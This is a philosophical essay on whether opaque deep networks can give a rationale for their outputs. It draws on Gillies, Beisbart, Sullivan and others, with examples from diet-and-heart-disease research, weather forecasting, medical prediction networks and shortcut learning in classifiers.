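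The barometer is the standard example of correlation without causation. Its reading often falls before rain, but moving the needle doesn't cause rain. Gillies's second example, heavy drinking and lung cancer, is less obvious. Heavy drinkers get lung cancer more often than other people, but most researchers think this is because more of them are heavy smokers. Smoking is then a confounder, a factor that is connected with both sides of a correlation and produces it.

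A confounder can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of heavy smokers and 1% of everyone else get lung cancer, and that drinking makes no difference. Suppose also that 600 of every 1,000 heavy drinkers smoke heavily, compared with 200 of every 1,000 other people. Then 64 of the 1,000 heavy drinkers will get lung cancer (60 smokers and 4 others), but only 28 of the 1,000 other people will (20 smokers and 8 others). The drinkers' rate is more than twice as high, so a program that predicted cancer from drinking would do better than chance. But a heavy smoker who gave up drinking and kept smoking would still have a 10% risk.

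Gillies's main case is the work of Ancel Keys, who studied diet and heart disease in seven countries between 1958 and 1964. In his five-year results, published in 1970, Keys compared the share of each group's calories that came from saturated fat with the share of the group who had died of coronary heart disease. The correlation was 0.84, so differences in saturated fat statistically accounted for about 70% of the variation in death rates between the groups (0.84² ≈ 0.71).

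Keys knew that this wasn't enough to establish a cause. The Japanese ate much less saturated fat than the Americans and had much less heart disease, but they might also have had protective genes. To check, Keys could compare Japanese people who had stayed in Japan with those who had moved to the United States and taken up an American diet. Gillies reports that the migrants had about the same rate of heart disease as other Americans, which ruled out the genetic explanation.

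Researchers also used experiments on rabbits and autopsies of people to work out a mechanism. Saturated fat raises the level of LDL cholesterol in the blood. Fats then get into the artery wall, where immune cells called macrophages absorb them and turn into "foam cells", which develop into the plaques that block arteries. Plaques can form in other arteries too, so researchers could extend the original claim to strokes. In a randomised trial in the United States between 1959 and 1968, people on a diet low in saturated fat had significantly fewer events such as heart attacks and strokes. Randomisation helps with confounders nobody has thought of, because chance tends to spread them evenly between the groups.

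Researchers still argue about most of this evidence, though Gillies presents the case as settled. Migrants change much more than the fat in their diet. In 1976 Michael Marmot and Leonard Syme studied Japanese Americans in California and found that those who kept most closely to traditional Japanese ways had about as little heart disease as people in Japan. The most Westernised had several times as much, and differences in the usual risk factors, including cholesterol, didn't explain the gap.

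The trials are also harder to interpret than Gillies's summary suggests. His American trial seems to be the one Seymour Dayton and colleagues ran at a veterans' home in Los Angeles. They replaced animal fat with vegetable oil, so the benefit may have come partly from the oil. About the same number of men died in each group. A larger trial in Minnesota, which Keys helped to lead, tested a similar change. In 2016, Christopher Ramsden and colleagues reported from its recovered unpublished data that the diet had lowered cholesterol but not deaths. Defenders of Keys's view reply that many of the patients were on the diet only briefly.

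A 2020 review by the Cochrane network, which pools the results of medical trials, found that eating less saturated fat for at least two years reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about 17%, with little or no effect on the number of deaths. The later steps of the mechanism have stronger support, since genetic studies and trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs both indicate that LDL causes plaques. Most of the remaining argument is about how much dietary fat and the foods that replace it matter.

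The critics could challenge each part of this rationale because Keys and his successors had stated each one. The dispute also shows that several kinds of evidence aren't enough if each has its own weakness.

### Whether enough data make theory unnecessary

Such an investigation can take a long time. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued that scientists could do without one. His article "The End of Theory" claimed that with enough data "correlation supersedes causation" and science can advance without coherent models or mechanisms.

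Gillies replies with the day-and-night rule. Civilised peoples could have recorded sunsets for thousands of years, and all their records would have agreed, because hardly anyone lived where the rule fails. In his updated version of the barometer example, a company collects air-pressure readings and rain reports from millions of smartphones and finds a very strong correlation, but a hacker who lowered all the readings wouldn't cause any rain.

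Geminus could work out at home that the sun doesn't set in an Arctic summer, while travellers had to go there to find out. Anderson could point to the travellers' discovery and say that the day-and-night example only shows a need for data from more places, but somebody who relies on data alone also can't tell in advance which missing places will matter.

In the barometer example, whether people need a mechanism depends on what they want to do. A forecast from a billion phones is good enough for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and Anderson is right that such a person doesn't need a mechanism. Someone who wants to change the outcome needs to know what causes it. So does someone who keeps using the forecast after the phones have changed, because a correlation can disappear along with whatever produced it.

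It is less clear that finding a cause always requires a theory. Gillies says that causal knowledge is always knowledge with a rationale, since establishing a cause takes theory and indirect evidence. But a good randomised trial can show that a drug works when nobody knows how. Doctors still don't fully understand what lithium does in the brain, after prescribing it for bipolar disorder for decades. Their causal claim is a rationale of a sort, because it explains why patients who take lithium do better, but it gives them little idea which patients the drug will fail to help.

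### Understanding the explanation

A correct theory in a library book doesn't give anyone knowledge with a rationale until somebody reads and understands it. Sosa's notion of reflective knowledge, which Otsuka was unsure networks would ever have, also puts a condition on the knower. Gillies thinks this notion is close to his own. He is less happy with "animal knowledge" as a name for the other kind, because people learn languages, the piano and chess, and animals don't, with the possible exception of bees in the case of language.

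Someone can understand how their own belief came about, which is part of reflective knowledge, and still lack a rationale for it. A doctor who knows that a network was right in 97% of the cases at her hospital understands something about where her belief in its next diagnosis comes from. This gives her a good reason to accept the diagnosis. But the network's record doesn't explain why this patient has the disease, so she lacks a rationale.

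*Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart 2025) summarises the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding. On her account, a person understands why something is so if they correctly believe that a certain fact explains it and also have six abilities. For example, someone might understand why dough that has rested for an hour no longer springs back under the rolling pin. Kneading tightens the gluten, a stretchy network of proteins, and resting lets it relax.

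A baker who understands this can follow someone else's explanation and give it in her own words. If she knows that the gluten has relaxed, she can conclude that the dough will roll out well, and if she notices that a dough rolls out well, she can say why. She can also reason in both directions about slightly different cases. She expects a dough that has rested for only five minutes to shrink back, and when a dough does shrink back, she can suggest that the gluten was still tight. An apprentice who has merely memorised the explanation, like Ryle's poor chess player, may be able to repeat it but won't know what to say about the five-minute dough.

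Beisbart wants to know when a network gives people explanatory understanding, and he proposes conditions broad enough to fit most existing accounts. There must be an explanation, which he treats as an argument whose conclusion is the fact to be explained. Not every argument explains its conclusion, so this one must also, for example, contain a law, describe a cause or mechanism, or follow a pattern that covers many different phenomena. It mustn't contain irrelevant information, as a well-known example from the philosopher Henry Kyburg shows. If a magician casts a spell on some salt and puts it in water, "all salt under this spell dissolves in water" is true and implies that the salt will dissolve, even though the spell has nothing to do with it.

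The explanation must also be correct, but Beisbart allows heavy idealisation and rules out only explanations that are wrong in every respect. The person must accept the explanation, be able to reason with it, and have a justification for accepting it. Beisbart doesn't require the feeling of having understood because, as the philosopher J. D. Trout warns, people have had that feeling about explanations that explained very little.

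Philosophers disagree most about the justification. Hills doesn't think that understanding why something is so requires knowing that the explanation is right. Suppose a student picks a book at random from a shelf of unreliable ones, and it happens to contain the true explanation of the tides. If he learns to reason with that explanation, he seems to understand the tides. But if he had to advise a ship's captain, he couldn't say why he trusts that book and not the one next to it. Beisbart finds it natural to require some justification, and it is hard to see how anyone who has to rely on an explanation could do without it.

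### Five tests

Between them, these accounts suggest five tests of a rationale. No single author lists all of them.

1. People can follow it. Socrates asked for an account that the expert can give, Aristotle for something that can be taught, and Hills for abilities that go beyond repeating the words.
2. It explains the result. A law, a cause or a mechanism can do this, and a good record of past successes can't.
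3. It has support beyond the cases the result was learned from. For the day-and-night rule, this support includes pendulums and tides.
4. It shows where the result fails, as the formula for sunset does for Nova Zembla.
5. Whoever relies on it has reason to think it correct. This is Beisbart's justification condition, and the student with the lucky book fails it.

Aristotle's fevers show how much correctness matters, but it isn't a separate test because people can judge whether an explanation is true only by looking at the evidence for it, which the fifth test covers. A rationale can pass a test partially. Keys's account is easy to follow and would explain the correlation if it is right. Evidence from well beyond the original seven countries supports it, but researchers still disagree about how strong that evidence is. A judge's written reasons have to meet a similar standard, with witnesses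 and documents in place of experiments.

Mathematics needs a different version of the third test. Aristotle mentions that people are amazed to learn that no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. To prove this, suppose the diagonal were exactly a/b times the side, with the fraction in its lowest terms. By Pythagoras's theorem, a² = 2b², so a is even, and we can write it as 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c² and b is even as well, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction was in its lowest terms.

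No amount of measuring could have established that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. The fraction 99/70 comes very close, since 99² is 9,801 and 2 × 70² is 9,800, and somebody who had tried a million fractions without success would still not know that the next one would fail. Leibniz concluded that necessary truths like this need a proof that doesn't depend on instances. In *Monadology* he describes how mathematicians trace theorems back to definitions, axioms and postulates. A theorem's support therefore comes from its premises, and it needs no further evidence if they are acceptable and every step of the proof is valid.

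The other tests change less. People still have to be able to follow the proof, and whoever relies on it needs a reason to think it contains no mistakes, either from checking the steps or from trusting someone who did. Some proofs establish a theorem without showing why it is true, so a proof can do well on the other tests and poorly on the second.

A proof can also show where a result stops holding. If we try the same argument on the square root of 4, we start from a² = 4b² and again find that a is even. But substituting 2c for a gives c² = b², which is not a contradiction. The argument fails, as it should, because the square root of 4 is 2, a rational number.

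Instances are still useful in mathematics. Leibniz compares this use to the checks people make to catch mistakes in a long calculation. Aristotle says that nothing would surprise a geometer more than finding a square's diagonal commensurable with its side. If she measured a square and found that the ratio of diagonal to side was exactly 99/70, she would conclude that her ruler was inaccurate.

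## The argument that opaque networks cannot supply a rationale

Before astronomers explained the rule about day and night, people could already state it in a sentence, and Keys could state his correlation as a single number before he looked for a cause. A deep network stores what it has learned as millions of weights. In *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, Gillies argues that people therefore can't do for a network's results what astronomers did for the sunrise. He makes the argument in a few sentences, which come to this:

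1. To give a result a rationale, people have to place it within what they already know and explain it by a theory, law or cause.
2. They can do this only if they understand the result.
3. People can't understand the results of deep networks.
4. So people can't give those results a rationale.

Gillies states the conclusion cautiously, writing that giving a rationale for something unintelligible "would seem impossible". He thinks similar considerations apply in law. The conclusion follows from the premises as long as "result" means the same thing in all of them.

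Premise 1 fits his own examples and, if we read it generously, most others. A judge connects the facts of a case to a law, and a mathematician connects a theorem to axioms. The lithium trials fit less well, because they established a cause with almost no theory.

Premise 2 is true if it means that people must understand a claim to explain it, but they don't also have to understand how somebody arrived at it. In 1913 the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan began sending G. H. Hardy in Cambridge pages of formulas, mostly without proofs, and he credited a goddess with some of his discoveries. Hardy could understand the formulas even though their source was obscure, and mathematicians have since proved most of them and found that a few were wrong.

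### The single prediction and the learned function

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what counts as the network's result. Suppose the result is the output for one patient, such as "Atrial fibrillation: 97%". A cardiologist understands this output and can look for a rationale herself. In atrial fibrillation the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting, so the beats come at irregular intervals and the small wave that normally precedes each one is missing. If she finds these signs in the trace, she has a rationale for the diagnosis. Her rationale comes from cardiology, not from the network, but the network's opacity did not prevent her from finding it.

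A doctor with a SleepFM forecast of Parkinson's disease is in a worse position, since she doesn't know what to look for in the recording, partly because nobody understands the link between sleep and the disease well enough. If researchers understood it better, she could check the forecast in the same way as the cardiologist. So for single predictions premise 3 is false, and whether people can find a rationale depends largely on how much they already know about the subject.

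Gillies probably has the other reading in mind. He compares a network's result to the rule about day and night, which is a generalisation from many cases. In a network, the closest thing to such a generalisation is the learned function, which turns any input into an output. Gillies says that people can't comprehend this function or reduce it to a simple formula they could comprehend.

This is much more plausible. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that mathematics and code specify a network completely, so someone who studies one doesn't have to worry, as a physicist does, that the equations don't match the material. Even so, theory predicts little about how networks behave, because they combine up to trillions of parameters in deeply nested functions and learn from messy data. Researchers do know some regularities. For example, more computing power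 usually improves performance, and a model retrained on new data tends to forget the old data. Nguyen contrasts these regularities with gravity, which follows the same law at the Earth's surface as at the Moon.

But if the result is the learned function, premise 2 becomes doubtful, because people can sometimes explain why a function gives good answers without being able to follow it. Beisbart discusses a network, also examined by the philosopher Helen Meskhidze, that imitates simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe. Nobody can work out the physics from its weights. Yet the simple explanation for its roughly correct answers is that the simulations follow known physics and the network reproduces what they calculate. Evidence from well outside the network's training supports this explanation, though the explanation doesn't show where the network departs from the simulations.

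In that case the theory came before the network. The argument is strongest where there is no such theory, and people have only a function they can't follow and a record of its successes. Unfortunately, these are often the subjects where people most want to use a network, because they have no other good way to make predictions.

### A prediction written as an argument

Suppose a scientist has trained an ordinary network, without building knowledge of the subject into it, and has obtained a prediction. Beisbart asks whether she now understands why the predicted event happens. His conditions for explanatory understanding first require her to have an explanation, so he looks for one in the network.

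His example is weather forecasting. In 2021 Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained networks to predict four quantities, including the temperature two metres above the ground, at points across the globe. The networks received the values of these quantities at two earlier times and some information about the terrain and sunlight. The combined forecasts of 32 such networks were only slightly worse than those of a leading European weather model, though the researchers had used almost no meteorology to build the networks. Later networks have done better than the traditional models.

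Beisbart treats each forecast as an argument:

- (i) At the starting time, the temperature and the other quantities have the values in the input.
- (d) The later values depend on the earlier ones in the way the network's function specifies.
- (r) Therefore, at the later time, the quantities have the values in the output.

The argument from (i) and (d) to (r) is valid, but a valid argument is not always an explanation, as the example of the salt under the magician's spell showed. An explanation needs a law, cause or mechanism. Since (i) only describes the weather at the start, (d) would have to supply one.

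It is hard to tell what (d) contains. For the three-neuron network in the first section, we could replace (d) with a one-line formula. For a weather network, the formula would contain an enormous number of weights, none labelled as a pressure or a force, and it wouldn't be a law that anyone recognises. It may be possible to break the formula down into simpler assumptions, one of which might be a law or describe a mechanism, but the scientist doesn't know this just from training the network and seeing it succeed.

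A traditional weather simulation is also an argument from earlier weather to later weather. Its premises, though, include the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, or an approximation to them. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u + f

Here ρ is the density of the fluid, u its velocity, p the pressure, μ the viscosity, which measures how strongly the fluid resists flowing, and f any other forces, such as gravity. The left side is mass times acceleration for a small parcel of fluid, and the right side is the total force on it, both per unit of volume, so the equation is Newton's second law applied to fluids. If the pressure is higher in the west than in the east, for example, the pressure force, −∇p, accelerates the air eastwards, and a forecaster can give this as part of the reason for a wind.

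The same equations apply to water in a pipe and air around a wing, so evidence from far outside meteorology supports them. Weyn's networks handle many different starting conditions, but nobody has reason to expect them to predict the flow in a pipe.

Nobody can follow all the steps of a weather simulation either, so it is opaque in Humphreys's sense. Yet scientists know that it contains explanatory laws because they put them there. Beisbart concludes that the real obstacle isn't this kind of opacity, but that scientists lack an informative description of what the network does, in terms of air and heat instead of neurons and weights. This also weakens Gillies's argument, since it means that people can have a rationale for a calculation's result without following the calculation in detail.

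A student who knows no physics can't explain a weather forecast, whether it comes from a simulation or a neural network. But the people who wrote the simulation had to know the equations. The people who train a weather network don't need to, so there may be nobody who could explain the network's forecast to the student.

Beisbart also mentions a problem of relevance. A scientist may want to know why there was a thunderstorm, but the network outputs a long list of numbers in which the storm appears as a pattern. Many of those numbers have nothing to do with the storm, so the argument that leads to them contains much irrelevant information. He doesn't rely on this point, because some networks do give "thunderstorm" as an output.

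He concludes that we can't tell whether such a network contains an explanation, which is weaker than concluding that it contains none. The difference has no practical importance for a forecaster who has to brief an airline this afternoon, because an explanation that nobody can state isn't a rationale. But it matters a good deal to a researcher, because it may be worth looking for an explanation inside the network.

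### How much success can show

Beisbart has no objection in principle to inferring that a network has picked up the laws behind the weather from how well it predicts the weather. If a network succeeded in an extremely wide range of cases, it would be plausible that it tracked the relevant laws or causes. But he thinks that today's networks have too narrow a range. They may succeed by using correlations, as the horse classifier did with its watermark.

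Large language models have a much wider range than a weather network, since they can answer questions about law, chemistry and cookery. It's not obvious that this is the right kind of range. Newton's theory covers tides and pendulums with the same few assumptions, whereas a language model might use different methods for different subjects. The model has also learned from texts in which people explain those subjects.

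A good record gives scientists a reason to accept (d), at least for cases like those they have tested, but it isn't an explanation. One wrong forecast would show that (d) is false, so a realistic version has to say that the function is usually or approximately right.

Another possible reply is that networks offer a new kind of explanation, and that reproducing a phenomenon is enough to explain it. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell suggested in 1996 that people might one day take "Can you explain it?" to mean "Can you grow it?", meaning produce it in a simulation. Beisbart rejects this because it would remove the difference between explaining something and describing it. For example, an accurate table of the Moon's positions would count as an explanation of its orbit.

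### Weaker kinds of understanding

Beisbart thinks scientists usually don't gain explanatory understanding from a network's forecast, but he describes several states that come close. In one, they accept that the network contains the right explanation without knowing what that explanation is. He compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is when you don't know yourself. This trust is reasonable if you have grounds for it, but it isn't enough for you to find the party.

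Scientists have such grounds when they know that the network uses quantities that belong in the explanation. For example, Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets and found that certain values inside it matched Newton's gravitational forces. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

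Long experience can also give a scientist a feel for a network. After thousands of runs, she may guess correctly which conditions will lead it to predict a thunderstorm and how the forecast will change if the air is warmer. Some philosophers would say that she has objectual understanding of the weather, meaning that she grasps how its parts are connected. Beisbart agrees, but he denies that she understands why a storm occurs, because she isn't reasoning from an explanation. She resembles Aristotle's person of experience, who knows which patients a remedy has helped.

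She could also use the network to answer questions about what would happen in other circumstances, by changing the input and running it again. The philosopher Paul Teller similarly suggested that people can use a computer to survey proofs that are too long for anyone to check by hand. Beisbart replies that with a network, any understanding would belong to the person and the computer together, but the question was what the person understands.

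Such questions have a further problem. A network that had learned to predict rain from barometer readings would still predict rain if someone had merely moved the needle. Its answers are a guide to what would happen only if the changed input is a cause of the outcome, or at least changes along with the cause.

Repeated runs can provide evidence about causes, though, if they are used carefully. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger discuss a model of the Earth's temperature that learned from data on the factors that warm or cool the planet. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but a network could do the same job. It reproduced the observed warming only when the human contribution was included, which suggests that human activity causes at least part of the warming.

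Beisbart accepts that the model contributes to understanding in this case, with two reservations. First, the comparison works only if removing the human contribution doesn't also remove or hide some other cause, and scientists need to know a good deal about the climate to be sure of that. Second, with only the model, they would know one partial cause of the warming but nothing about how that cause produces it. They can give a full explanation because they already know from physics how greenhouse gases trap heat.

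### How a network works and what it has learned

People may not know how a network learns and calculates, and they may not know what it has learned from the data, meaning which features of the data its success depends on. Gillies doesn't separate these two problems when he says that networks are unintelligible. The philosopher Florian Boge separated them in 2022, and Beisbart largely agrees with his conclusions. Boge regards them as two dimensions of opacity because researchers can reduce either one without reducing the other.

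For instance, Ravid Schwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby studied how networks change during training by measuring how much information each layer carried about the input and about the right answer. The layers first gained information about the answer and then lost unneeded information about the input. (Later work found that this pattern depends on the activation function.) The task was to classify patterns of dots on a sphere, and it made no difference what the dots stood for. We can therefore learn something from the study about how networks learn, but not about any subject they might learn about.

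Spencer Chang and colleagues did the reverse in particle physics, and found out what a network relied on without examining its weights. The network was trained on simulated data to distinguish traces of a hypothetical new particle from ordinary collisions. They adjusted the data so that the particle's mass no longer helped distinguish the two, and retrained the network. For one version of the particle, the network could then no longer distinguish them at all. For another, it still did somewhat better than guessing until the researchers also removed a quantity related to the directions in which particles flew out.

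A rationale depends much more on what a network has learned than on how it calculates. A physicist can connect mass and direction to a theory of particles, but she can't do much with the fact that layer four loses information late in training. So premise 3 may be false of what a network has learned, even if it is true of the network's calculations. This premise seems to me the weakest point in the argument.

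Chang's team knew which quantities to test because physicists had produced the data from a theory they understood. Boge is concerned about networks that search for unusual events without such guidance. One of them might discover a new kind of particle using a feature for which physicists have no concept, so they wouldn't know what to remove from the data. But physicists may later develop a concept they lack. The muon surprised them when they identified it, and they eventually found a place for it in their theories.

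### Comparisons with people

Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who writes about deep learning, thinks critics hold networks to a standard that people don't meet. He calls this mistake "anthropofabulation", roughly, comparing machines with a fantasy of how people think. He argues that people's decisions are opaque too, so opacity can't show that networks and brains work in fundamentally different ways.

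Gillies agrees about skills. Someone who recognises a friend's face has no idea how she does it, and Gillies thinks we probably know more about how networks work than about how brains do. But a judge has to give clear, well-argued reasons for a verdict, because an appeal court may examine them.

Buckner could answer that a judge's stated reasons may not be what led to the verdict, since people often misreport their own motives. This does little damage to Gillies's reply, because an appeal court can check whether the evidence and the law support the verdict without knowing how the judge reached it. The written reasons are still valuable as a rationale, even if they don't explain the judge's decision well.

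Juries are a more awkward case for Gillies. In England and the United States, they normally convict people of serious crimes without giving reasons. Courts accept this partly because the evidence was presented in public, so an appeal court can ask whether a reasonable jury could have reached that verdict. A rationale is available in such cases, but the jury doesn't have to state it. By the same reasoning, a network's output could have a rationale that someone else supplies, as the cardiologist did.

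Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also start from a comparison with people. They imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550 out of 1,000. She asks why. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 neurons, with about 150,000 connections, and lets her watch the network process some 100,000 numbers about her. She points to a neuron in the middle whose output is 13,483 and asks what that shows about her. The bank can't tell her, nor can it say whether her score was low because of her income, her late card payments or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

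They observe that people have always explained and justified their decisions without knowing anything about the networks of neurons in their heads. Explaining what a system does therefore doesn't require knowing its internal structure, and they are tempted to conclude that such knowledge is irrelevant too. They think the meaning of a system's outputs depends on outside factors such as its history and use, whether the system is a person or a machine.

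They are right that it's unnecessary, and this counts against any version of Gillies's argument that requires people to follow the weights. But people can do without neuroscience because they can explain themselves by talking. A loan officer could tell Lucie that she missed four payments last year, and she could check her bank statements and dispute it. SmartCredit produces only a number. Its programmers trained it to match the scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases, and the training data didn't include the assessors' reasons.

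The internal structure may still be relevant. If a careful accountant suddenly becomes reckless and a scan reveals a brain tumour, the scan helps explain his behaviour. The Eiffel Tower experiments likewise taught researchers something about a language model that they couldn't have learned from its answers alone. Cappelen and Dever admit that they haven't given Lucie a way to get a justification out of SmartCredit. If it did mark her down because of the French film fans, she may never find out unless somebody investigates how the network treats that part of her data.

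## Drawing a rationale from the training data and outside evidence

Lucie's bank can't make sense of SmartCredit's weights, but it can read the old applications that the programmers used to train the model. It can also check in its own records whether fans of French film really miss more mortgage payments than other people. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this kind of evidence matters more than the weights. When an opaque network doesn't help people understand what it predicts, she thinks the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the factors the model relies on to those at work in the world.

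Gillies considers opacity the main obstacle. If Sullivan is right, people could get a rationale for a network's results by studying the data and the world, without examining most of the network.

### Two programs and a checkerboard

Sullivan describes two computer programs that calculate factorials. The factorial of 4, written 4!, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. One program rewrites 4! as 4 × 3!, then 3! as 3 × 2!, and so on until it reaches 1, and only then multiplies. The other multiplies as it counts up, so its running product goes from 1 to 2 to 6 to 24. The programs take different steps but always give the same answer. If a climate model uses factorials, a scientist can use the model to explain a climate pattern without knowing which program calculates them.

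Someone who doesn't know what a factorial is won't learn much from a program that turns 4 into 24 and 5 into 120. Sullivan concludes that hidden steps are often harmless if people know, at a higher level, what the program does. She thinks people who build a network know this, because they chose its data and training method and then tested it.

Sullivan also discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this goes on until no coin has to move. A coin with eight neighbours stays when five of them are of the other kind (62.5%) and moves when six are (75%). The rule therefore allows a coin to stay in a minority, but the board still ends up divided into clusters of the same kind.

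The coins move in a different order each time, but nobody has to follow each one to understand the result. If the coins stand for people of two races and the empty squares for vacant houses, the model shows that segregation could result from individual preferences alone, without racist institutions. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. It doesn't show why a particular city, such as Chicago, is segregated, because banks that refused mortgages to black families could have produced a similar pattern.

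When Schelling introduced the model, nobody had evidence that preferences like these drove people's moves in real cities. Years later, the geographer William Clark tested it against data on Americans' housing preferences and found limited support. Sullivan thinks this evidence about house-hunters, rather than any new knowledge about the coins, allowed the model to explain something real.

### Three equally opaque networks

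Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. People can learn more from some than from others, so she argues that something other than opacity must explain the difference.

Link uncertainty is lowest for a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Andre Esteva and colleagues reported in 2017 that it did at least as well as dermatologists at recognising skin cancer. Doctors already know a lot about what melanoma looks like, and they decide mainly by eye whether a mole needs a biopsy. Sullivan therefore thinks they can use the network to help explain that decision to a patient. Most of the training photographs showed white skin, but she thinks this only limits which patients the explanation applies to.

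She may be too confident about this case. In 2018 some of the network's developers reported that their algorithm was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers were correlated with cancer in the training data. Doctors know what melanomas look like, but that knowledge supports the network's answer only if the network relies on that appearance too.

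Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) built Deep Patient, which forecasts illness from hospital records, at Mount Sinai in New York. It is small by today's standards, but philosophers still argue about it. The researchers used the records of about 700,000 patients and described each patient by up to 41,072 items, including diagnoses, drugs, procedures, laboratory tests and the topics of doctors' notes. The network had three layers of 500 neurons. During training, the computer blanked out some entries at random, and each layer in turn learned to fill in the blanks. The finished network reduces a patient's record to 500 numbers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. Its first layer alone has 41,072 × 500 weights, or about 20.5 million.

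Miotto and colleagues made the forecasts with a separate random forest for each of 78 diseases, trained on the network's 500-number summaries of 200,000 other patients. They used the records of 76,214 further patients up to the end of 2013 to forecast which new diagnoses they would receive in 2014. According to a 2018 review, *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*, the forecasts were over 90% accurate, and forecasts for individual patients were up to 15% better than with other methods. The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "no" would also do well on any disease that few people get.

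The researchers used some medical knowledge to choose which diseases Deep Patient would forecast. A doctor removed those that depend on behaviour, such as HIV, or on outside events, such as injuries. But the system did badly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The researchers suggested this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests a patient has had doesn't help much in predicting whether they will develop it. Sullivan infers that Deep Patient partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, as well as the development of disease.

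The way the researchers prepared the data makes this more plausible. They counted how often each type of laboratory test appeared in a patient's record but left out the results. The data therefore showed that a doctor had ordered a blood sugar test, but included the reading only if someone had mentioned it in the notes. A doctor who suspects a disease orders tests for it, and the diagnosis may follow a few months later. A network that detects this pattern is partly forecasting what doctors will conclude from what they already suspect. A hospital could use such forecasts to plan its staffing, but they don't explain why anyone falls ill.

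Sullivan finds the most link uncertainty in a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published in 2018. They trained it on dating-site photographs of white Americans to estimate whether a person was gay or straight. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape.

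As they noted themselves, though, the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues followed up with a survey of 8,000 Americans. Using seven yes-or-no questions on things like make-up, hair length, glasses and working outdoors, they could pick out the lesbian in a pair of women about 70% of the time, compared with 71% for the network using one photograph of each woman. Sullivan adds that the network treats orientation as fixed and binary, and that other research counts against the hormone theory.

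These comparisons show that the link matters, but they don't show that opacity is unimportant. If three plants get the same small amount of water and different amounts of light, the differences in their growth show that light matters, but all three might still have grown better with more water.

### Looking for the link

Sullivan's idea can also help someone judge a particular network. Suppose a neurologist wants to know whether SleepFM's forecasts of Parkinson's disease have a rationale.

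She could begin by listing what the inputs might stand for. Most people who spend a night in a sleep laboratory were referred by a doctor, so a recording may partly reflect the complaint that brought them in. It may also reveal a prescription, because some drugs change brain waves. In hospital records, the number of tests could stand for symptoms, a doctor's suspicion or good insurance. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, imagines a postal district where an old polluted site makes people more likely to get cancer and the way the police work makes them more likely to be arrested. The same input would then stand for pollution in a medical model and policing in a criminal justice model.

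Next, she could check whether any of these proxies could account for the network's success. She might compare patients of the same age and sex who were taking the same drugs. If the network can no longer predict which of them will develop Parkinson's, its score came from those factors. If it still can, something else in the recordings must be contributing to its predictions.

Finally, she needs independent evidence about what that something is. One candidate is muscle activity during dream sleep. Most muscles normally go limp while people dream, but in a condition called REM sleep behaviour disorder they don't, and the sleeper may kick or shout. Ronald Postuma and colleagues followed 1,280 people with this disorder and estimated in 2019 that almost three-quarters of them would develop Parkinson's or a related disease within twelve years. SleepFM receives muscle signals, so it could be detecting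 this activity. Researchers could test this by removing the muscle activity from the dream-sleep parts of the recordings and seeing whether the forecasts get worse.

How much evidence she should ask for depends partly on what would happen if the link were wrong. Sullivan argues that no purely scientific rule can determine the right amount.

### How much people need to know about the network

The last step of the neurologist's investigation is about the network as well as the disease. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart think this is a general problem for Sullivan. (Beisbart's later argument about weather forecasts also concerns what people can learn from a network they don't understand.)

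They object first to the comparison with factorials. A short rule gives the factorial of any whole number, but nobody can write down a rule that correctly identifies every handwritten digit. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10²³⁶, and the standard collection for training and testing contains 70,000 images. So people know the right answer for only a tiny fraction of the possible images, and they can't follow the function that the network computes. Schelling's model also differs from digit recognition, because he chose its rule himself and could state it in a sentence.

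Räz and Beisbart also doubt that Deep Patient provides even a how-possibly explanation of disease. Sullivan writes that Deep Patient explains how it is possible to predict many illnesses with a single model. They reply that this is a fact about prediction, whereas Schelling's model describes a possible cause of segregation.

Räz and Beisbart's main argument is that nobody fully understands why networks succeed on new cases. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of a set of images, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "truck", and trained networks on them. The networks learned the nonsense labels almost perfectly, which they could do only by memorising them. Yet the same kinds of network do well on new images when trained with the right labels, and existing theory couldn't explain the difference. Räz and Beisbart conclude that a network may be succeeding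 for the wrong reasons. A theorem bounding its errors even in the worst case would make this less likely.

Such a theorem might not help much with shortcuts, because these theorems usually cover new cases from the same source as the training data. The horse classifier did well on such cases because they carried the watermark too.

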